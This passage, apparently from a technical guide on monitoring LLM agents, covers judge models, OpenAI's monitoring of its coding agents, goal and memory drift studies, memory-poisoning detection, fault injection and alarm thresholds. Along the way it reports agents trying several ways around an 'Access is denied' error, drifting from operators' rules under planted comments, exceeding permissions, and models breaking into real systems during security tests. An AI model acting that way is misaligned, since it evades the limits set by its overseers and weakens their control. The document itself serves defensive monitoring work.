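Operators often save money by calling the judge only after the cheap monitor raises an alarm. In this example, the judge then reads 125 runs instead of 1,000. But if the judge can dismiss the alarm, the result is the table's last row, because a faulty run is reported only if both the monitor and the judge flag it. To catch faults that the monitor misses, the judge must also read some runs that the monitor did not flag. For the refund agent, it could read every run that is about to make a large payment.

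### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

The largest known use of a judge on real agents is inside OpenAI. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as it stood in March. A judge based on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and looked for actions that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It covered more than 99.9% of the traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups.

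The judge reviewed each session within 30 minutes of it ending, assigned a category and a severity, and alerted staff to suspicious cases. People saw only the conversations it flagged, which limited their workload and the loss of privacy. A review after the session is too late to stop a harmful action, but OpenAI said faster reviews might eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest level. The alerts led to at least one improvement. After an agent tried several ways around an "Access is denied" error, OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewording them made such incidents less common but didn't eliminate them.

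A thousand moderate alerts is at most about one for every 10,000 runs. At the false-alarm rate of Dubey's judge, 10 million healthy runs would have produced 520,000 alerts. OpenAI's system must be far more selective at this level of severity, which makes human review possible. The alert count doesn't show how many serious cases the system missed.

OpenAI also reported that the judge flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the judge catches misbehaviour people notice, but those cases are probably the easiest to detect. If an agent quietly uses a wrong number, like the invented 55, both the employee and the judge may miss it, so the error would appear in neither count.

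The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports. If there were only ten and the judge caught them all, it could still miss up to 26% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. With 300 reports, that limit would be about 1%. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much its judge misses in ordinary use. Agreement with employees also doesn't show how the judge would perform against a model trying to evade it.

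A company could better estimate how often the judge misses faults by having people read a random sample of the runs it passed as healthy. If missed faults are rare, the sample has to be large. When one in 1,000 passed runs contains a fault, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them still has a 37% chance of finding none.

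## Detecting drift in an agent's behaviour

A rule or a judge model usually checks one run at a time. An agent can pass every check and still work differently in December than it did in June, for example by giving up sooner on failed lookups. To detect this change, a monitor has to compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline, a record of what is normal.

Researchers use the word "drift" for three different problems:

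- **Goal drift** is a departure from the assigned goal within one long run.
- **Memory drift** is a change that comes from notes the agent stored in earlier runs and reads again later.
- **Drift across runs** is a lasting change after someone replaces the model, the prompt or a tool, or after users start asking for different things.

The same five steps apply to each, but the details differ:

| Step | Goal drift | Memory drift | Drift across runs |
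|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a baseline | The current goal, and runs of the same task without distractions | The same run with one stored note made harmless | Runs from a healthy period, and fixed test tasks |
| Choose a measure | Share of actions that serve the goal | The next action and the final outcome | Tool use, retries, length, cost, success |
| Compare | Late steps with early ones, or with the undistracted run | Two continuations from the same point | The new period with the old one |
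| Test against noise | Repeat with different random seeds | Repeat each pair and take the majority result | Shuffle whole runs between the periods |
| Find the cause | Look for the goal in the text the model received | Neutralise the notes one at a time | Change back one component at a time |

There is no agreed threshold for identifying drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the proposed measures of goal drift as early and not standardised, and notes that an agent that adapts its subgoals sensibly can look much like one that is drifting.

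### Goal drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal drift in a simulated investment firm. An agent managed a portfolio with one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while news articles and emails from colleagues favoured a competing one, such as profit. None of these messages contained an instruction to change the goal.

The drift score is the share of the budget the agent invested in line with its goal in a baseline run without pressure, minus the same share under pressure. If the agent invested 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Comparing against the baseline keeps ordinary mistakes out of the score.

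All four models drifted in tests with 20 random seeds. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the prompt was plain, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was emissions. A prompt that told the agent to pursue only its goal and ignore the other one significantly reduced drift for every model. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

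Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift*, and every model except the old GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But several models did drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Many of them could identify the correct goal but still failed to sell the stocks that conflicted with it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across the experiments. If a monitor responds to an alarm by calling in a stronger model, that model may therefore pick up the drift from the weaker model's trace.

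Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini left part of the portfolio in the wrong stocks until the prompt specified that the budget included stocks it already held. An operator who sees drift should therefore reread the prompt before attributing it to the model.

Coding agents can drift from their instructions towards behaviour that looks responsible. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule and twelve coding requests, then planted comments in the code that argued against the rule. One rule told the agent to use a stored login check because it was faster, while the comments argued for checking again each time. A judge model found no deliberate violations by GPT-5 mini at the first request, but by the ninth GPT-5 mini had broken this rule in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast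 1 rarely broke it.

Across the experiments, GPT-5 mini and Haiku broke rules mainly when the rules conflicted with security or privacy. An operator might welcome the extra security check in this example, but the agent had stopped following its instructions. A test of its first few answers would have missed that. Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the code for fixed patterns, which they found more reliable than using a judge.

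### Goal drift in ordinary work

Agents doing ordinary long tasks seem to drift much less than these experiments suggest. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from scratch, which took about 1,000 model calls on average. The harness compressed the agent's context several times during each run. A judge model reviewed samples of the agents' work from each quarter of the run and found that 96% to 100% of the sampled operations served the task. On the largest builds, Kimi K3's worst quarter was the first, at 84.5%, so forgetting over time can't explain that low score.

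On the largest builds, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter. Nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, typically because someone had approved an addition after the agent wrote the plan. A monitor that compared each step with the original plan would have raised false alarms. These figures rely on a judge's opinion of whether the agent was working on the right thing. They also don't measure quality, since an agent could stay on task and still build a poor game.

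The goal can also change. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests agents whose users revise a request partway through. Performance fell much more in these conversations than in control conversations with the same number of turns but no revisions, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. In one group of tests, agents commonly put a new value in the wrong field of a tool call. If the shop replaces order C with order D during the refund run, the monitor has to update the baseline, or it will flag the correct payment for D and accept one for C.

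None of these studies gives a rate that an operator can apply to a new agent. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) has 648 test cases in which agents may exceed their permissions, but it includes only cases where the agent had drifted in at least two of eight trial runs. Its failure rates are therefore bound to be higher than those in everyday use.

To find the cause of goal drift, an operator can start with the exact text the model received at the step where it went wrong. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between a goal that is missing from the later text and one that is present but tied to the wrong object. In the refund run, the harness might have trimmed the instruction to pay, or the agent might have kept the instruction but attached C's amount to order B. Repeating the goal could fix the missing instruction, but it probably wouldn't fix the mix-up,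 which calls for a record that ties each amount to its order.

### Why long runs fail more often without drift

An agent's success rate can fall as runs get longer even if the agent doesn't drift. If every step succeeds with the same probability r and one failure ruins the run, a run of H steps succeeds with probability rᴴ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will therefore complete only 37% of 100-step runs.

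*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured this decline in 10,664 runs with nine models, all now old. In the most agent-like of the four tasks, the agent followed a hidden chain by inspecting one item at a time. Seven models always succeeded with two steps, but none succeeded more than 33% of the time with sixteen. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 100% at four steps to 67% at eight and 27% at sixteen. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per figure, so small differences between models mean little.

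In long runs, accuracy per step also fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But a wrong account balance early in a run makes every later balance wrong too, so part of this fall could be one mistake carried forward. A monitor that looks for drift should count new mistakes separately from inherited ones.

Mittal also tested whether trimming the agent's history helps. Doubling the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the agent kept its full history and by about 50% when the history was trimmed. Operators often trim the history to save money, so they have reason to check this result on their own tasks.

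Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks are unreliable. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and forecasts 42% success over eight steps, but its own formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

### Evidence that drift can level off

Drift doesn't have to keep growing as a conversation gets longer. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three open-weight models play customers with a fixed goal. At each turn, they used KL divergence to measure how much each model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, their reference model. KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

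They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, the divergence tends to rise or fall towards −a/b and settle around that level. With a = 2 and b = −0.1, it would settle around 20. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4, and it dropped to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal during the conversation. Reminders also improved a judge's ratings of the models. For an agent, the harness could restate the goal at regular intervals with little overhead.

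The conversations lasted only about ten turns, so they can't show what happens after hundreds of steps. Random error alone can also make b negative, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one, so the fitted line is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a stable level can be bad if the agent settles into ignoring part of its instructions.

### Drift that comes from stored memory

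Some agents save notes after a run and read them in later ones. Suppose the refund agent saves "When a refund lookup fails, use 55". The next day, it may pay 55 after a single timeout, even though its goal, model, prompt and tools haven't changed. Restarting the agent doesn't help, because each run already starts with an empty context.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the responsible note by replaying the run. It restores the agent to just before an action and lets the agent continue twice, once with its original notes and once with a single note rewritten to remove the suspected instruction, keeping everything else the same. It repeats each pair three times and takes the majority result.

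They compare the two continuations for action drift and outcome drift. Action drift means the agent's next action differs in its tool, its arguments or the order of its calls. Outcome drift means rewriting the note stops an attack, prevents a policy violation or lets a failed task succeed. The refund agent shows action drift if it retries order C without the note but pays 55 with it. If the retry then returns 35 and the agent pays the correct amount, the note caused outcome drift as well. If the tool is still down and the agent reports the failure, avoiding the wrong payment counts as outcome drift only if a rule forbids such payments.

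Replaying a run for every note is too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues used the replays to train a smaller model that predicts each note's effect before the agent acts. This table shows the smaller model's results with an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, alongside those of Claude Opus 5, which judged the notes after seeing a few examples. Both recall figures were measured while allowing false alarms on 10% of the harmless notes.

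| Test collection | Notes that caused drift | AUROC | DriftGuard's recall | Claude Opus 5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.94 | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.94 | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.83 | 55.2% | 39.8% |

Of 1,000 notes like those in MPBench, DriftGuard would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96. It rewrites flagged notes instead of deleting them, which limits the damage from a false alarm.

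In all three collections, leaving the action labels out of training reduced accuracy more than leaving out any of the three outcome labels. This makes sense because a changed action shows a note's effect immediately, whereas the outcome also depends on what happens afterwards.

In live tests, DriftGuard greatly reduced the harm from planted notes. The success rate of one type of attack fell from 77.4% to 3.3%, and the agent's task completion rate rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. The system added about 1.5 seconds per task. But Pan and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, not honest mistakes such as the 55, and changed only one note at a time, so they could miss two notes that are harmful only in combination.

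### Comparing tool use with the stability index

Drift across runs often shows up first as a change in simple counts, such as how often the agent uses each tool. One way to compare two sets of shares is the population stability index, which Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, lists among the measures used to monitor ordinary machine learning systems. For each tool, q is its share of calls in the baseline and p is its share in the new period. The index adds up (p − q) ln(p/q) over all the tools:

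| Tool | Baseline share, q | New share, p | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read refund | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
| List orders | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Pay | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1374 |

The index is about 0.14. It is 0 when the shares are identical, and it rises when a share increases or decreases. Values above 0.1 count as a moderate change under a common rule of thumb, and values above 0.25 count as a large one.

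That rule ignores sample size. Even if nothing has changed, two samples will rarely have exactly the same shares. With k tools, n new calls and m baseline calls, chance alone produces an average index of roughly:

(k − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

With three tools, a very large baseline and only 20 new calls, the index averages 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 when nothing has changed. Using the rule of thumb, we would then wrongly report a moderate change more than a third of the time, and the index would be 0.14 or more about a quarter of the time. With 200 new calls, the average falls to 0.01, and an index of 0.14 is strong evidence of a change if the calls are independent.

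The index also fails if a tool is missing from one of the samples, because the logarithm is then infinite or undefined. A tool that accounts for 20% of calls will be missing from a sample of 20 calls about 1% of the time by chance. Adding a small amount, such as half a call, to every count keeps the index finite.

### Why calls in the same run don't count separately

Calls within a run are not independent, but the formula treats them as if they were. When order C times out, the refund agent makes three identical calls because of one broken lookup. A single run stuck in a loop could add a hundred calls to one tool and make the agent's overall behaviour appear to have changed.

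A correction from survey statistics roughly estimates the size of this effect. If each run has c calls and the correlation between calls in a run is ρ, then n calls carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (c − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 200 calls from ten runs of 20 calls each carry only as much information as about 30 independent calls. Chance alone would then give an average index of about 0.07, instead of the 0.01 expected if all 200 calls were independent.

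It is easier to shuffle runs than to estimate ρ. A program pools the old and new runs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the index. It repeats this 1,000 times. If only ten of the shuffles give an index as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The program must move whole runs, so that calls from the same run stay together. If one customer makes many similar requests, the program should keep that customer's runs together too.

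### Composite indices and text measures

Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures, including tool choice, the order of calls, answer length and how often a person has to step in. The list is a useful starting point, but the study simulated drift rather than observing it in working agents. Its best-known figure, a median of 73 interactions before drift appears, comes from the simulation's assumptions, as does the fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%.

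The design would also need changes before anyone used it on a real agent. Rath takes the first 20 interactions as the baseline and compares them with windows of 50. With three tools and one call per interaction, chance alone would give an average stability index of 2 × (1/20 + 1/50) = 0.14, the same as in the example above. If twelve independent measures each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm 46% of the time. Rath requires a low score in three consecutive windows, but this helps less than it seems to if the windows overlap.

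Drift measures that compare meaning depend heavily on how they are set up. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) compares users' prompts with short "anchor" texts that describe good and bad working habits. The score is a prompt's average similarity to the three closest good anchors minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. When the anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUROC on 100 artificial prompts was only 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of concrete actions raised it to 0.79.

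The AUROC later reached 0.92, partly because Wang added anchors modelled on prompts the system had misclassified in that same test. The abstract also gives 0.83 for prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test contains no result, only a statement that one will follow. More importantly, the system scores what the user writes, so it would give the refund run the same score whether the agent paid 100 or 120.

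Another idea is to measure how much each message in a system depends on the one before. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, argue that information can get lost between components that all report success. When they replaced messages in recorded conversations with other messages from the same conversation, their measure of dependence fell by 87% to 92%. They haven't yet tested whether it detects drift, so its recall and false-alarm rate are unknown.

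### Separating a changed agent from changed requests

Suppose payment calls rise from 20% to 35% of the refund agent's tool calls. The agent may have started paying without reading the amounts first, or customers may have started asking about one order at a time, so each payment needs fewer lookups. Live runs alone are often not enough to tell which happened.

Fixed test tasks can show whether the agent itself has changed. A shop, for example, can save a set of requests with known answers, along with a copy of the data the tools return, and run its agent on them every night. If the results change, the agent has changed, because the requests and data are the same. If only the live runs change, the likely cause is a change in the customers, the live data or a live tool. An agent with stored memory should do the tasks once with empty memory and once with a copy of its current notes, since a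 difference between the two results suggests that the notes are the cause.

To find the cause, the shop can restore the old prompt, tool description or model version one at a time and repeat the tasks. This is much easier if every trace records the prompt version and the model that responded. If the change was intended, the shop needs a new baseline and new alarm thresholds.

Smaller changes take more test runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop needs about 200 runs before the change and 200 after. The runs should use different tasks as far as possible, because repeating one task 200 times shows only how the agent does on that task. A running total such as CUSUM can combine results from many nights to detect a gradual change.

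The tasks also go out of date. If customers start asking for refunds in foreign currencies and the test set includes no such requests, the agent could fail at all of them while its nightly score stays the same. The shop should regularly add new kinds of requests but keep the old ones so it can compare results over time.

### A model change that went unnoticed

A hosted model can get worse without any change on the customer's side. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first complaints, in early August, were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. The company began investigating in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent.

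According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests to Claude went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice the problems for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that the company serves Claude on three hardware platforms, which makes such faults harder to prevent. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows fixes in place by 12 September, more than a month after the first complaints.

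A similar incident may have occurred in 2026, but the evidence is weak. Trend Reader's *Anthropic's Claude Code Postmortem* (2026) describes complaints in April about inconsistent answers and unrequested changes to code, and reports that Anthropic had published a postmortem. But the article dates the symptoms from early August, which matches the 2025 incident.

Intermittent faults are hard to detect from an average score. If a bug ruins 1% of responses, a test suite's normal success rate of 90% falls to 89.1%, and detecting that drop reliably would take about 18,000 test runs before the change and as many after. A narrower check can be far more sensitive. For example, if the bug puts characters from an unrelated alphabet in 1% of answers, and healthy answers almost never contain them, a program that looks for them has a 95% chance of finding at least one affected answer in 300. A request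 sent to the wrong server may leave no such sign in the answer, and customers usually cannot see which server answered.

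## Testing a monitor before relying on it

A monitor is usually least reliable when it is new. It has no record of how the agent normally behaves, so its alarm threshold often comes from another system. Nobody has confirmed that it receives every step the agent takes. If it raises no alarms on its first day, the operator can't tell whether the agent worked well or the monitor missed its mistakes.

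### Moving a threshold to another agent

Dubey fitted his statistical monitor to healthy runs by an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B, then used it unchanged on an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks, tools and injected faults followed the same plan for both. On the Llama agent, the monitor's AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey refitted it to healthy runs by the Llama agent, its AUROC rose to 0.885. The monitor had done poorly at first because its baseline came from a different agent.

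Moving the monitor from the 7B model to a smaller one in the same family also reduced its performance to about chance. This result is harder to interpret because refitting the monitor raised the AUROC only to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may simply be hard to detect.

Dubey advises matching the model, tools, settings and response times when collecting a baseline. He left response times out of the released version of his monitor because they depend on the machine. If they were included, moving an agent to a faster server could trigger alarms on good runs.

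Sometimes a monitor still ranks runs well on a new system but its threshold no longer works. This happened on the outside collection of 1,882 runs described earlier, where the AUROC was 0.745 but the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. If the false-alarm rate was in fact 5%, the monitor flagged failed and healthy runs about equally often, so its alarms didn't help the operator tell them apart. A new threshold might not have helped much, since most of the failed runs ended too soon after the fault. On ATBench, the other outside collection, the same monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31.1% of unsafe runs.

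The best monitor on one system may also not be the best on another. The simpler method that scores each step separately did about as well as the main monitor on Dubey's own data, but its AUROC on ATBench was 0.457.

Borrowed accuracy figures for a judge model can mislead in the same way. Dubey simulated a system that calls a judge only when the statistical monitor flags a possible problem. With the judge accuracy he had assumed, the system caught 82% of the failures that judging every step would have caught. With the lower accuracy he measured on a real judge, that share fell to 43%. The system still made few judge calls, so an operator who checked only the cost would have missed the drop.

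### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose the refund shop grows to 10,000 runs a day and 2% of them are faulty. It installs a monitor that catches 54% of faulty runs and raises false alarms on 17% of healthy ones, as Dubey's did in one comparison:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 108 | 92 | 200 |
| Healthy runs | 1,666 | 8,134 | 9,800 |

Only 108 of the 1,774 alarms are true, or about 6%. If a person takes two minutes to check each alarm, the shop needs 59 hours of checking a day, and 92 faulty runs still get through.

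In general, if p is the share of runs that are faulty, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is:

pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F)

When faults are rare, better recall barely raises the share of alarms that are true. Even if the monitor caught all 200 faulty runs, that share would be only 11%. To make half the alarms true at a recall of 54%, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 17% to 1.1%.

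### How much a clean test proves

Dubey's totals and coverage checks did far better on the same runs, raising no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. But a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can easily raise none in 63 runs. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate still consistent with the test at 95% confidence. For 63 runs, that rate is about 4.6%, which could mean about 455 false alarms a day.

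The first three rows of this table use test sizes from Dubey's fixed checks. The last row uses the approximate test size the shop would need for a limit of ten false alarms a day.

| Healthy runs tested, with no false alarm | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible | False alarms a day in 9,800 healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,537 |
| 63 | 4.6% | 455 |
| 1,825 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

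The statistical monitor's 17% false alarm rate is uncertain too. It comes from 11 false alarms in 63 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 29%, or roughly 1,000 to 2,800 false alarms a day.

These limits hold only if the test runs are independent and resemble the runs the monitor will check in use. Testing 63 refunds for the same customer would prove less than testing 63 for different customers. The tests also have to use the settings the agent will run with in service. In Dubey's runs with a higher randomness setting, the statistical monitor's recall was 40% instead of 54%.

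### Confirming that every tool call is in the trace

Before testing any alarms, the shop should check that the trace is complete by comparing it with other systems' records. The refund run made seven tool calls, so its trace should contain seven tool spans. The payment company's list should show one payment of 120 at the same time as the span for step 7. If a payment on that list has no matching span, the agent can move money without the monitor recording it.

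The comparison should include awkward cases, such as a cancelled run, a resumed session and a task that the agent hands to a second agent. For failed calls, the harness's own count is a better reference than the order system, because a request that timed out may never have reached that system.

If a span is missing, Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Troubleshooting* recommends following the data through four places that can each drop it without an error: the application, the library that creates and batches spans, the collector, and the program that stores the traces. The quickest first test is to print the spans on the agent's machine, which bypasses the network. If the missing span appears there but not in the monitoring tool, the fault is later in the path.

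Correct settings on the agent's machine don't guarantee that the spans will arrive. Elastic's *No application-level telemetry visible in Kibana* describes central settings that can override the local ones. One turns off traces while leaving logs and metrics on. Another makes a program pass trace identifiers to other services without exporting any spans of its own.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a gap in coverage in the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic used an agent to find transcripts in which the model might have had internet access, but the agent missed a set of them. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff came across the missed set while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth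 incident in it. A more accurate scan would still have missed this incident, because the scan never received the transcript.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The known incidents were a small test of recall, but a search that misses up to about half of similar cases could still catch all four.

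### Injecting known faults

Once the trace is complete, the shop can cause failures on purpose and check which alarms go off. It should do this in a test environment where the payment tool moves no money.

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues built a tool for this called llmmas-otel, which they present in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026). It adds both OpenTelemetry spans and faults to an existing system of agents. A developer marks a few points in the workflow, runs a task without faults, then switches on a fault and runs the same task again. Both traces have the same structure, so the developer can compare them side by side. The last column applies the tool's faults to the refund agent:

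| Where the fault enters | Faults available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent to another agent | Delay, loss, shortened text | The payment agent gets a list without order C |
| Message received from another agent | Delay, loss | The payment agent never gets the total |
| Tool call | Delay, timeout, missing tool, malformed result | The refund tool times out on order C |
| Model call | Delay, timeout, rate limit, network error, malformed output | The model stops answering after step 6 |

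None of the built-in faults makes a tool return a wrong value in the right format, such as 55 for order C when the shop owes 35. Developers can add their own faults, and this one is worth adding because it is the most dangerous for the shop. The monitor may well miss it, in which case the shop learns before launch that it needs a second source for the amounts.

The tool also labels each injected fault in the trace. The labels help the developer, but the shop has to remove them before the monitor reads the trace, or a judge model could find a fault by reading its label. AgentChaosBench removed such signs for the same reason.

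Seyedghorban and colleagues have so far tested the tool only with delays, not with a monitor. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, delaying one model call by a second lengthened the whole run by an average of 48 seconds but a median of only about 14. A few very slow runs must have raised the average, and some of the slowdown could be ordinary variation between runs. A fair comparison therefore needs many runs with the fault and many without it.

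Alarms also vary between identical tests. Dubey ran 25 live cases, five for each of five kinds of fault, and then repeated the set. His system raised 21 behavioural alarms the first time and 18 the second. None came from the cases with invented facts, which he leaves to a separate check of the figures. A team that injected each fault only once could easily conclude that a monitor catches a fault it often misses.

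Injected faults tend to be easier to catch than natural ones, so a good result on a test that uses them mainly shows that the alarms work. The share of faults caught in the test isn't a reliable estimate of the share the monitor will catch in service.

### Running silently beside the agent

In a silent trial, the monitor reads live runs and records its alarms, but it can't block anything and nobody acts on them. The shop's other safeguards, such as a person who approves payments, have to stay in place during the trial.

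The shop should first count the alarms, which requires no labels. With the figures above, the monitor would flag about 18% of all runs on the first day. Because nearly all runs are healthy, the false-alarm rate must also be close to 18%. The shop should also record when each alarm arrives and when the agent requests the payment, to see how many alarms come in time.

Measuring recall requires people to label unflagged runs as well as flagged ones, because the faulty runs a monitor misses are among the unflagged runs. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the day's 1,774 flagged runs and find 12 faulty ones, then read 800 of the 8,226 unflagged runs and find nine. Scaled up to the whole day, that is about 106 faulty runs caught and 93 missed, so the estimated recall is 53%.

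Even after reading 1,000 runs, the shop has only a rough estimate of recall. Nine missed faults in 800 runs is consistent with anywhere from 42 to 176 missed faults in the whole day, which puts recall between about 38% and 72%. The figure of 106 caught faults is also uncertain, which widens the range further. Reviewers will probably judge more fairly if they read flagged and unflagged runs mixed together, without knowing which are which.

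### Setting the threshold

The labelled healthy runs can also set the threshold. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when a run's score is higher than that of every healthy run collected so far. If new runs resemble the old ones, the chance that a new healthy run exceeds all n earlier ones is:

1 ÷ (n + 1)

With 15 healthy runs, the minimum that Dubey requires, this chance is 1 in 16, which means about 613 false alarms a day. With so few runs, the shop can't make a more cautious choice without guessing how high a healthy score could go. To reduce the expected number of false alarms to about ten a day, it needs nearly 1,000 healthy runs.

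At 10,000 runs a day, the shop could collect 1,000 runs in under two and a half hours, but about 20 of them would be faulty. Under this rule, a single faulty run with a very high score could set the threshold so high that the monitor almost never raised an alarm. Someone therefore has to check the runs first. For refunds, a program can do most of the checking by comparing each payment with the shop's books.

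The shop should also set the monitor's alarm threshold according to how many alarms its staff can handle. If they can check 50 false alarms a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.5%. The shop should then measure recall at that threshold, using runs that weren't used to choose it. If recall is too low, the shop needs a better monitor or more staff.

A monitor is harder to evaluate once it is in live use. If operators stop every flagged run, they never learn which ones would have ended well. One solution is to let a random sample of flagged runs continue when the next action is harmless, and record how they turn out.

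### Alarms for missing data

*When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The two look the same on screen, but only the second requires action.

An ordinary alarm tests a condition on data that arrives, so it can't tell a healthy machine from one that has stopped reporting. Elastic's *No-data detection in Kibana Universal Alerting* gives a query that lists every machine that has reported in the past 12 hours, finds when each last did so, and shows those that have since gone quiet. The 12-hour period is a compromise. A longer period requires more computation, but a machine that stays silent for longer than the period drops off the list. A team with only a few agents can avoid this by keeping a fixed list of the ones that should be reporting.

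How long a silence should last before it triggers an alarm depends on traffic. If 10,000 runs a day arrive independently and are spread evenly, about seven start every minute. The chance that none start in a given minute is roughly 0.1%, so an alarm after one quiet minute would be false about once a day, and an alarm after two would almost never be false. If only one run starts every ten minutes at night, a silent half hour has a 5% chance of occurring normally, so it is weak evidence of a fault.

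Observe's *Negative monitoring* recommends looking for positive signs of trouble where possible, such as a crash signal or a missing heartbeat (a message that a program sends at regular intervals). It also suggests waiting a little before raising an alarm when data arrive irregularly. For the refund agent, the heartbeat could be a small test that runs every five minutes and reads a dummy order. The test runs even when the shop is quiet, so if its trace doesn't arrive on time, something between the agent and the monitor has stopped working.

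The alarms can be broken even when the trace is complete, so the test run should occasionally include a known fault, such as an unsupported payment to a dummy account. If the monitor fails to flag it, the shop should get an alarm.

Partial losses are harder to notice because the dashboard still shows some activity. The shop can compare the number of customer requests with the number of traces and check that every tool request in a model's output has a matching tool span. If 400 requests produce 280 traces, the monitor is missing 30% of the runs.

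Outages at a monitoring service can cause this. On 28 July 2026, customers in one region of Grafana, a widely used monitoring service, had trouble sending data. According to Grafana Labs' *Partial OTLP Write Outage in prod-us-east-3* (2026), intermittent failures began around 08:00 UTC, and the worst period ran from 15:30 to 17:45. The company confirmed that the outage affected logs and thought it might have affected traces. It posted the notice at 19:40, nearly two hours after the worst period ended, so a customer who relied on the status page would have learned of the gap too late to respond.

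### The monitoring tool as software

A monitoring tool can have bugs, and its updates can change what it reports even when the agent stays the same. OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions can change, and so can its more established parts. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry released a new major version of its JavaScript library, with a guide to the changes that break existing code, and announced that it was deprecating the collector's batch processor.

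Phoenix, a tool from the company Arize for storing and examining traces, changes even faster. Its version number went from 15.0 to 19.0 between late April and mid-July 2026. Arize's *Release Notes* describe several changes that could affect a monitor built on it:

- From version 15.10, Phoenix converts OpenTelemetry's fields for generative AI to its own format when the data arrive. Messages and tool calls from some recording libraries now appear in full without changes to the code. A rule that searches those fields could start to match runs it used to miss.
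- Version 18.0 changed which sessions a time filter includes. It now returns any session that overlaps the chosen period, so a daily count can change overnight and look like drift.
- Version 15.5.1 fixed a bug in which removing an automatic check from one dataset deleted the shared check itself. A team could have lost a check because another team tidied up its own data.

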